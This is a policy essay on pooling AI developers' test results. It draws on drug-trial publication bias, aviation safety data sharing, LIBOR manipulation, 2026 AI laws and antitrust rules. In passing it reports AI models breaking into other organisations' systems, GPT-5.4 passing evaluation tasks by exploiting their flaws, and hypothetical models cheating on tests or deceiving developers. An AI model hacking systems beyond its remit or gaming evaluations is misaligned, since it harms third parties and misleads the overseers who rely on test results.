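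The review found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments or followed them up, and the sponsored studies more often hid well who was receiving which treatment. But the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often. A pooling body that graded AI developers' methods with a standard checklist could therefore give good marks to slanted evidence. For example, a drug company can compare its drug with a weak rival, just as an AI developer can run its own model at maximum effort and a rival's at the default setting.

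*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors, because companies may simply sponsor trials of better drugs. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. ScienceBlog gives the example of Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, which beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded but in only one of three with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much, but Oostrom's initial analysis covered 509. The trials' observable features did not explain the gap in reported effectiveness, but the failure to publish some results explained an important part of it.

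### What compulsory filing revealed

Researchers usually can't count unpublished trials, but they could for antidepressants. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register the trials it intends to rely on with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. When it applies for approval, it must report the results of that planned analysis and submit the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians use to check those results.

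*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what journals had published about the same trials.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgment | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgment | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
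| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA's files contained 74 trials, of which 38 (51%) were positive. The 11 trials in the fourth column had all missed their planned main outcome. Nine of the articles on these trials omitted that result, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favorable one.

The average benefit over a placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. The published trials averaged 0.37 on the FDA's figures, so about 0.06 of the 0.10 difference came from trials missing from the journals. The other 0.04 came from how the articles presented the results. A register that listed every trial but let companies choose which outcome to report would have fixed only the problem of missing trials.

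The FDA learned this from trials the companies had run, not by testing the drugs itself. The companies supplied data to both the FDA and the journals, but only the FDA required complete results and a plan made in advance. An outside laboratory that repeated all 51 published trials might have found smaller benefits, but it would not have learned that another 23 trials existed. For AI, this suggests that requiring developers to file every test of a certain kind could reveal more than a modest programme of outside testing, and would probably cost less.

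Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. Every drug still beat the placebo when all its trials were combined, so the published results had exaggerated a real benefit. The study covers only drugs that the FDA later approved. Turner used to review drugs for the FDA and might be inclined to think well of its files, but anyone with access to them can check the counts.

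Doctors got little benefit from the files while they stayed at the FDA. For eight of the 12 drugs, the researchers relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. If a pooling body collected every AI result but published only a general summary, the public could likewise get little benefit from the results.

### Whether public registration helped

Requirements to register trials publicly took effect in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to report results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials (47%), up from 11% for the older drugs, counted the same way. They also exaggerated the drugs' benefit half as much, by 0.05 rather than 0.10.

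That is a clear improvement, although the sample is small and other things had changed too. Even so, journals had published only the two positive trials of vilazodone, one of the new drugs, and none of the five negative trials that the FDA also had. The paper lists no public registration number for any of the five unpublished trials, so a doctor would have had no easy way to find out about them.

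Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a more striking change among large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been on the public register before publication. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so researchers might have claimed success in nearly half of them if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

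The comparison can't show that registration caused the fall, because every registered trial was also newer, and good new heart drugs may have become harder to find. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before 2000, so many of them were probably already under way when they were registered. Registering at that stage can stop researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering a plan before the trial begins.

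Registration also doesn't guarantee that results will appear. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that only 36% of completed trials from 2007, the year the US register began accepting results, had posted any there. For earlier years, the share was between 9% and 25%. An AI register would need a deadline for results and someone to follow up with developers that miss it.

Making trial plans public may not remove all of the sponsor's advantage. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a publicly available plan and 84% of those without one. The difference could easily be chance, and both figures may be high partly because doctors cite successful trials more often. Still, a company can publish an honest plan for a trial designed to favour its product.

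### Airlines that share their flight data

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) with the industry in 2007. Airlines voluntarily contribute two main kinds of data: automatic recordings of what each aircraft did, such as its speed and height, and reports in which pilots and other staff describe mistakes and hazards, usually without risking punishment. The FAA (2020) told Congress that the programme had agreements with 45 commercial carriers and access to more than 31 million flight records, up from under a million in 2007.

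MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, looks after the data, so airlines don't have to trust their regulator or each other with it. The FAA pays for the programme, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2017). The process has several steps:

1. Each airline removes the names of its crew and company before sending anything.
2. MITRE removes details that could identify a flight, such as the aircraft's registration number, and then combines the recordings with staff reports, radar and weather data.
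3. A board with members from government, airlines, manufacturers and unions decides which questions analysts may study.
4. The board sends the findings to joint teams from government and industry, which decide what to do. Each airline can also compare itself with the average but can't see any other airline's figures.

*Knowledge Discovery from Aviation Data* (Melby, 2009) describes an early version of the system in which MITRE could analyse the airlines' flight data but kept no copies of it. An AI pool could similarly reduce its security risk by leaving the records with developers and sending them queries to run, though it would then rely more on the developers' honesty.

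ASIAS rules forbid using the data to punish contributors and allow its use only to find and reduce safety problems across the system. DOT OIG's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, found that this kept most FAA inspectors out. Only about 70 FAA accounts could open the confidential data. Of the inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS and answered a survey, 74% said that national trends would help them oversee airlines. The FAA had planned to share such trends from 2010, but a follow-up audit (DOT OIG, 2021) found that inspectors still couldn't see them.

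### Whether the flight data made flying safer

ASIAS has produced some useful findings. In one study, analysts investigated a rise in false or unnecessary warnings that aircraft in Northern California were too close to the ground. They then found other places with the same problem, and the FAA developed a measure to reduce the warnings. Reducing them was probably worthwhile, because pilots who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

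It is much harder to show that the programme has prevented accidents. The FAA's report relies mainly on the growth of the database, an industry award and praise from participating airline executives. DOT OIG found that only five of the 76 safety measures that the main joint team had identified since 2007 resulted from the confidential data. Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* gives a total of 19 measures. Neither figure is a count of crashes prevented, and fatal airline crashes are so rare that a few good years could be luck. Nearly all the large airlines joined, so there is no good comparison group either.

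Even with all this data, a risk could go unnoticed. In January 2025, an Army helicopter hit a passenger jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, and 67 people died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes independently of the FAA. Its chair, Homendy (2026), told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the FAA's own tracking data showed aeroplanes and helicopters on two routes near the airport had come within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times since 2018, and within 500 feet 348 times. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis among the factors that contributed to the accident.

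Analysts had not agreed on what to count. An early estimate reported by FlightGlobal was 15,214 "close-proximity events" in just over three years. In 85 of them, according to WFDD, a public radio station, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Broderick reports in *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident* that one of the FAA's main risk tools detected no near-collisions over a three-year period. Price (2026) told the NTSB in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first estimates from ASIAS conflicted with later ones and that there was no standard definition of a close encounter. An AI pool would have the same problem if each developer used its own definition of a serious incident.

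The reports also didn't come from everyone involved. Army helicopters had been in close calls near the airport, but Price found none in the Army's safety reporting system, and the Army did not routinely monitor its helicopters' flight data. An analyst who relied on the Army's records would have missed the danger.

The crash weakens the FAA's claim that ASIAS finds dangers before they cause accidents. One crash doesn't prove that the programme is useless, especially as the causes included a badly placed helicopter route and an overworked controller. The most revealing data already belonged to the regulator, so dishonest airlines were not the problem.

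### LIBOR and the trimmed average

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from each other. At its peak it determined the payments on contracts worth some $300 trillion, from mortgages to complicated bets on interest rates. Until 2014, the banks' own trade association ran it. Every working day, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 a.m. For much of LIBOR's history, the dollar panel had 16 banks. The organisers discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the remaining eight.

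This is a trimmed average, meant to limit any one bank's influence. Suppose eight banks report 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the organisers drop the two lowest and two highest. The average of the remaining 3, 4, 5 and 6 is 4.5. Now suppose the bank at 6 wants a lower rate and reports 1. The reports are then 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, the middle four are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the average falls to 3.5. The organisers discard the false report, but it still lowers the result because it moves another bank's honest report of 2 into the middle group.

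An ordinary average would have fallen less, from 4.5 to about 3.9. Trimming helps most against extreme lies. If the bank had reported −100, the trimmed average would still be 3.5, but the ordinary average would be −8.75. Trimming protects much less against several small lies. If the bank at 5 also reported 1, the trimmed average would fall to 2.5. If all eight banks instead reported one point below their true figures, the trimmed average would be one point too low.

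Banks had two reasons to lie. First, their traders held contracts whose value depended on the rate. On a contract that pays three months' interest on $10 billion, a change of a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000. Second, during the financial crisis, a bank that admitted to paying high rates looked as if it was in trouble. The organisers published each bank's estimate under its name every day, so many banks had reason to report low figures at the same time.

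Outsiders first became suspicious when they compared the banks' Libor estimates with other prices. In spring 2008, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that several banks' estimates of their borrowing costs looked too low given what investors were paying to insure against those banks defaulting. At about the same time, a Barclays employee told an official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the bank was not reporting an honest rate. Investigators later found proof in emails and chat messages in which traders asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to move them up or down. In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million, and other banks later paid billions more.

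Even then, false figures were hard to identify, because banks were answering a hypothetical question about the rates at which they could borrow. In 2022, a US appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not shown that the bank couldn't have borrowed at the rates it submitted. Honest banks were often guessing too. In 2017, the head of Britain's financial regulator said that for one version of LIBOR, about a dozen banks had made only 15 relevant transactions between them in 2016.

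Regulators first tried to repair LIBOR with a new operator and closer supervision, then decided to replace it. Most versions ended in 2021, and banks stopped submitting estimates for the dollar rate in June 2023. The main American replacement, SOFR, is based on actual overnight loans secured by US government debt. Its British counterpart, SONIA, discards the highest and lowest quarters before averaging, like LIBOR, but uses real transactions. LIBOR's main fault was therefore its reliance on banks' estimates, which better averaging could not have fixed.

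### Which case AI most resembles

| Data | Supplier's gain from misreporting | Chance of being caught | Number of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials in the FDA's files | Large, because approval depends on them | High, through advance plans and raw data | Many companies, but usually one main sponsor per new drug |
| Drug trials in journals before registration | Large, because they influence doctors | Low | The same companies |
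| Flight data in ASIAS | Small, because nobody may use it as a punishment | Fair for altered recordings, lower for missing ones | More than 40 airlines |
| Bank estimates for LIBOR | Large, and new every day | Low until investigators read private messages | 16 banks on the dollar panel for many years |
| AI developers' test results | Probably large when customers or governments rely on them | High for public tests, low for private ones | About half a dozen leading developers |

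Test results in system cards are most like drug trials published in journals before trial registration, because readers can't see what the company left out. The antidepressant study therefore gives some idea of what a complete set of AI results might reveal, but not of how much it would differ from the published results.

The comparison with drug trials fails in three ways. A drug trial takes months and involves many doctors and patients, so it is hard to keep completely secret, while a developer can test a model overnight and delete the results. Developers also keep changing their models after testing them, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. Finally, the FDA can make companies file everything because they need its approval to sell a drug, but an advisory body would have no such leverage. It might get some of the benefit by asking developers to state publicly that they had filed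 every test of a certain kind, since a false statement would be more embarrassing than an omission.

LIBOR is a better guide to claims that depend on a company's opinion, such as a statement that a model poses a low risk. Like the banks, developers would be answering a question with no exact answer, and they could lose business by answering candidly. A pooling body should ask for the records behind such opinions instead of averaging them. Outsiders can check many AI results by re-running the tests on public models, whereas nobody could check what a bank would have paid for a loan it never took. Developers also have less temptation than the banks did to make tiny daily adjustments, because AI scores don't directly determine the payments on trillions of dollars of contracts.

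LIBOR also suggests a drawback to naming developers, because publishing each bank's estimate under its name gave weak banks more reason to lie. An official British review in 2012 recommended waiting three months before publishing individual estimates. Naming does less harm when somebody can check the figures, so a pooling body could name developers immediately for results it had re-run and wait longer for those it could not check.

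ASIAS is probably the best model for incidents and near misses. Developers, like airlines, can learn from each other's accidents, and they are more likely to describe their mistakes if nobody will punish them for it. However, an airline whose plane crashes loses customers and may go out of business, whereas much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who never bought it. Developers might therefore have less reason to look for problems. They also have no equivalent of a flight recorder to capture the same measurements on every system.

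Anonymity would also be much harder to provide in AI. Suppose five developers report their serious incidents and the body publishes an average of 12. A developer that had 4 incidents can work out that the other four developers had 56 between them, and industry gossip may help it guess whose they were. With more than 40 airlines, the same subtraction reveals almost nothing about any one of them. An AI pool could withhold the figures and share only descriptions of what went wrong, but experts might recognise a developer from the details.

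Confidential reporting can't do the job of a regulator, as the FAA's inspectors found. Aviation deals with this partly by having separate channels for mandatory and voluntary reports. Air traffic staff must report certain kinds of event, and ASIAS combines these reports with the voluntary ones. AI developers could be required to report a short list of incidents under their own names, with a confidential channel for everything else, as long as a confidential report did not excuse them from making a required one.

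## Laws that require or restrict the sharing of results

Researchers could compare published drug trials with unpublished ones because American law made companies file both. As of December 2026, no AI law required developers to file that much. Several made developers send summaries of their results to a government or hire outside auditors, but few assigned anyone to compare what different developers sent. Developers could compare results among themselves, but antitrust law made them wary of it.

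### What Europe collects

The European Union has the most demanding rules. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Felstead notes that duties like these raise safety standards across the industry in a coordinated way, without companies having to agree among themselves.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign it at the time, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the Act's requirements. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter send a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the developer's tests and their results, and includes at least five randomly chosen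 examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Five examples provide some item-level data but are a weak check. If a model cheated in 10% of its attempts, five random examples would include no cheating 59% of the time, while 30 would include none only 4% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more examples and should probably do so routinely.

The signatories all report to the AI Office on the same topics, so it is in a good position to compare them. The public sees much less, because signatories have to publish summaries only when doing so helps to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

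The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. The panel can help develop tests, and can issue a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to demand information it needs from a developer. None of the bodies proposed in 2023 would have had such a way to compel evidence. But the panel still has to persuade the Commission, and the Act doesn't require the panel to publish comparisons between developers.

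The Act did not let the Commission enforce these rules until August 2026. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that in June the Commission confirmed a deal with Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, so the Commission was still relying partly on negotiation.

### State filings in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. When they release a model, those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card. The law sets no format for the results, so it does little to make them comparable.

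Every three months, these large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Only staff who need the information may see it. From January 2027, the office will send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymous totals for incidents but not for test results.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The 2026 incidents in which research models from three companies broke into other organisations' systems probably didn't qualify, unless a model had deceived its developer in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk.

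The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might break this rule by publishing the best of ten runs on a weapons test as a typical result, although it could argue that it acted reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Someone could therefore check the redactions later, as METR did for one of Anthropic's risk reports, but the law doesn't set up a routine review.

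New York's RAISE Act copies much of this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' requirements for published reports identical. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The law differs most in what it lets the state do with the information. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives the job to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which can:

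- pass developers' confidential risk summaries to other government bodies;
- include anything it considers relevant to the safety of advanced models in its yearly report, starting in 2028;
- consider extra requirements for what developers report or publish.

With these powers, the office could plausibly require every large developer to file a common record for each test, and report on the differences. It would also have a secure income, because large developers must share its costs. But its yearly report can't reveal trade secrets, and the office isn't obliged to compare test results. The penalties are also modest. The amendment cut them to a tenth of the original amounts, so a developer now risks at most $1 million for its first violation and $3 million for each later one.

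### Laws on outside verification

Three states passed laws in 2026 to encourage or require outside checks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records that California's governor approved the state's law on 9 September. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it lets the state designate organisations with suitable expertise, independence and methods as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but does not require developers to hire them. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors.

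Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a pilot in which up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) will assess AI systems against state standards. A company whose system passes can use the result as evidence in its favour if it is sued. This encourages companies to take part, but if they can choose their verifier, they have a reason to prefer a lenient one.

Only Illinois makes checks compulsory. Its SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies, but the law doesn't name an authority to license them. Each developer's audit would produce a separate report, and Kalkar and colleagues mention nobody who would have to compare them.

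Two federal proposals would go further. The Great American AI Act, which two members of the House released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would have CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, license IVOs to audit developers twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require assessments every six months by IVOs that the Department of Commerce licenses, and would have CAISI develop standards for them. Either would give the federal government a good opportunity to require one format. Neither had become law by December. If the FRONTIER AI Act doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

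The House draft would also override some state laws. Analyzing a similar plan from OpenAI, Khan (2026) warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that if Congress overrides state laws before federal standards and tests exist, developers could spend years under neither state nor federal requirements. A pool that relied on filings in California and New York would then lose that source of information.

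Khan also says that reports under OpenAI's plan would not be comparable until someone specified what they should contain, when they were due and where developers should file them. A regulator would need the full version, and someone would have to settle disputes about redactions. Under the plan as written, the developer would write the report and decide what to leave out.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes something closer to a pool. Developers would tell the federal government every three months how much of their AI research they had automated, and the government would publish a combined report each year. This would give officials the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report on the speed of its research. ARI is an advocacy group that campaigns for federal regulation, so it has a stake in the idea. Its plan would at least put government examiners in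 charge from the start and bring in private verifiers only once enough good ones exist.

### Federal agreements and the White House Accord

CAISI is part of NIST and works through voluntary agreements. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026) reports three more in May 2026. It may therefore hold results from most leading American developers, but the agreements don't require it to publish a comparison.

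In June 2026, President Trump ordered a framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers can decline (Newsday, 2026). A White House official told Semafor that the framework was ready by the deadline of 1 August (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). But the White House did not publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026), and advocacy groups were still asking for it in September (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether every developer faces the same tests or who receives the results. A later president could also cancel the framework as easily as Trump cancelled a mandatory Biden-era requirement in January 2025.

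On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The Accord creates no legal duties, though CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

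CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed on deadlines. By 31 December they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance.

The auditors will report to each company's own board, and the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The government could therefore have no results to pool, even if all six audits are honest. The administration may still ask for more. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of its AI task force, said in an interview quoted in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that officials would not just wait for companies to say they had done their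 work. The task force's report is due around the beginning of February.

| Measure | Who receives what | Who could combine test results | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Office: a report on each model | The AI Office, with advice from the scientific panel | Act in force; code voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Public: summaries of results. State: confidential summaries on internal use | Nobody has this task | In force |
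| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with a new state office | The new office, if it chooses to | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Nothing compulsory | Nobody that Kalkar and colleagues mention | Signed in September |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Findings from a voluntary pilot | Nobody that Kalkar and colleagues mention | Enacted in May |
| Illinois SB 315 | Findings from yearly audits | Nobody that Kalkar and colleagues mention | Enacted in July; audits from 2028 |
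| Great American AI Act | Findings from audits twice a year | Possibly CAISI | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Findings from assessments twice a year | Possibly CAISI or the Department of Commerce | Introduced in July, not law |
| CAISI's agreements | CAISI: access to models for testing | CAISI, at least internally | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Company boards: auditors' reports | Nobody has this task | Voluntary; deadlines on 31 December and 31 January |

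### Why competitors hesitate to share

Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, and exchanging information can have much the same effect as an agreement. If two developers learn from a pool that neither has a much better model coming soon, each can raise its prices with less fear of losing customers, even if they have never discussed prices. Felstead's examples of risky information include planned release dates and prices, which a rival might be able to infer from access to an unreleased model.

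In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk who favours more collaboration, thinks most joint safety work would probably be legal under this rule. But a company can spend a great deal on lawyers before a court agrees, and uncertainty alone may deter it from collaborating.

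A pool's legal risk depends heavily on what members have promised to do with the results. In one scheme Felstead discusses, a shared auditor tests every developer's models, and each developer promises to pause some of its work if a rival's model fails. A court could see this as a limit on output, because one company's failed test would hold back another company's products. A developer that reads a pooled report and decides on its own to delay a model runs little risk, since it has made no agreement with its rivals. An advisory body therefore faces less legal risk than the consortium proposed in 2023, which could have coordinated a pause.

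Compulsory filing also reduces the antitrust risk. Felstead notes that developers would not break antitrust law if they paused because a law required it. The same should be true if a law required them to send results to a regulator, as long as the regulator doesn't pass one company's secrets to another.

### The old rule for surveys

American companies used to have a simple recipe for pooling data. In the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages in health care that met these conditions:

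- A third party ran the survey.
- The data was more than three months old.
- At least five suppliers contributed to each published figure.
- No supplier accounted for more than a quarter of any figure.
- Readers could not work out what any one supplier had reported.

Companies in other industries took the same approach. The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the FTC withdrew it in July. Justice Department officials argued that modern software could extract useful information even from old, combined data.

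A pool of four AI developers would have failed the old test, so a pool of five would have failed as soon as one left. Five developers could have passed if the body weighted their scores equally, because each would then account for 20% of the average. They would have failed if the body weighted scores by number of users and one developer had 40% of the users.

A survey could fail these conditions and still be legal, but the government made no promise to leave it alone. Hospital prices are also much more useful for collusion than, say, the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. A pool of four developers could still be lawful today, but its lawyers would have to argue the case on its merits.

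In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew separate guidelines that had protected joint research if at least three other independent groups were doing comparable work. A pool of five leading AI developers would probably not have qualified, because only about half a dozen exist.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 still offers some protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research, including testing and the exchange of research data. Partners that notify the government in advance also risk paying only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose in court. The Act doesn't cover agreements to restrict products, or exchanges of sales and price data that aren't reasonably necessary for the research. Developers that wanted to pool test results could probably use the Act if they signed a contract and limited their cooperation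 to testing.

### The lawsuit and the request for a waiver

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The case concerns the pace of development, not the sharing of test results. It may be hard to win, because the subscribers need to show an agreement, and executives can make similar public statements without having agreed to.

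Still, the suit shows that developers can face legal challenges from parties other than the government. Crowell & Moring suggests that the regular meetings planned under the Accord may also raise antitrust concerns.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on the idea. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

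Guidance would be quicker and would avoid giving a few powerful companies special treatment. But as Felstead points out, it doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. It would therefore not have prevented the subscribers' case, and only Congress could reliably block such suits.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Felstead supports a draft bill that would do the same for information about risks from advanced AI, if companies share it to prevent, investigate or reduce those risks. This bill would protect a pool well, but companies might claim that a conversation about release dates was about safety. A narrower bill could protect only results that developers send to an independent body, which would remove most of the need for rivals to talk to each other. Until a bill passes, a new pool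 could ask the Justice Department to review its plans in advance.

### How an average gives away a rival's score

In a small pool, averages can reveal test scores in the same way as incident counts. If four developers take a test and the body publishes their average, 50, a developer that scored 60 can work out that the other three averaged 46.7, but not what any one of them scored. If there were only two developers and the average were the same, it would know that the other scored 40.

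Developers can learn more by sharing their scores with each other. If the developer that scored 60 and another that scored 55 do this, they can work out that the remaining two average 42.5. Three developers that share their scores can work out the fourth's exactly.

When membership changes, the published average can reveal an individual developer's score. If a fifth developer joins and the average rises from 50 to 54 while the other scores stay the same, any reader can calculate that the newcomer scored 70. An unannounced exit may also reveal a score. If the developer with 60 leaves the original four and the average falls to 46.7, anyone who guesses that one member has left can calculate its score.

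This matters only for results that the developer has a good reason to keep private. If anyone can run the same test on a public model, the body may as well publish the scores with names attached. The remedies are for unreleased models, internal incidents and similar material. Each remedy makes the advice less useful in some way.

### What the remedies cost

Delaying publication is the simplest remedy, because rivals can learn less from old results about what is coming next, but officials also learn less from them. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, after a three-month delay, the best models would be able to handle tasks about one and a half times as long as the published results showed. The body could delay public reports but warn governments about serious dangers immediately.

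Reporting results as ranges hides exact scores. If the body says only that two developers' average score is between 45 and 55, the developer that scored 60 can tell only that its rival scored between 30 and 50. But officials would not see a rise in the average from 46 to 54, while a rise from 54 to 56 would move it into the next range. Wide ranges are fine for deciding whether a whole industry has a problem, but poor for judging whether one model is safer than another.

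Tiered access gives different readers different amounts of detail. Kalkar and colleagues would give policymakers anonymous summaries, and arbitrators only the parts of a report that concern the dispute before them. A business that uses a model would learn how the model performed in that business's setting, but not the developer's secrets. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits.

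Kalkar and colleagues suggest protecting the full reports with security checks on evaluators and controlled environments that limit what people can copy, like the "data vaults" mentioned in the EU's Digital Services Act. An evaluator that mishandled secrets could lose its licence.

For a pooling body, this is probably the best of the remedies, because a few people can still see everything. The body would need to keep developers' staff out of that group, even if their companies were members, and should let the officials it advises see developers' names. The main drawback is that everyone else has to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence. Letting a second group of experts read the same material and publish any disagreement would reduce this drawback.

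Computation on protected hardware would let even fewer people see the data. Each developer encrypts its results and sends them to a computer with a sealed-off area in its processor. The processor proves which program it is running, so developers can check that they agreed to that program before they release the keys. The program then decrypts the results inside the sealed area and releases only the agreed answer, such as the number of developers whose models failed a particular task.

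This protects the data from the body's own staff as well as from rivals, but the answer can still reveal the data behind it. If the answer is an average of two developers' scores, each developer can work out the other's score. The hardware also doesn't ensure that developers supply honest data. The staff can't read the transcripts, as reviewers did when they discovered that GPT-5.4 had passed some of METR's tasks by exploiting flaws in them. The method is therefore better suited to running a fixed calculation on results that have already been checked than to investigating why a model failed.

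## Whether governments and developers act on the findings

Nobody has to follow a pooling body's advice, so the body could protect every developer's secrets, comply with antitrust law and reach sound conclusions without changing anything. Outside evaluators have published findings about AI models for several years, so there is now some evidence of how often developers and governments act on such findings.

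### What followed 211 adverse findings

The most systematic count is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations released between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

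Most of these findings gave no particular company a reason to act, so the team narrowed the list to 211 adverse ones. Each was empirical, concerned a model or developer that readers could identify, and described something that might be a credible hazard under developers' published safety frameworks. Using those frameworks was sensible because it judges companies by standards they wrote themselves. Of the 211 findings, 179 also met the team's predefined criteria for significant risk.

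For 154 of the 179 (86%), the team found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and say explicitly that it was responding to the finding.

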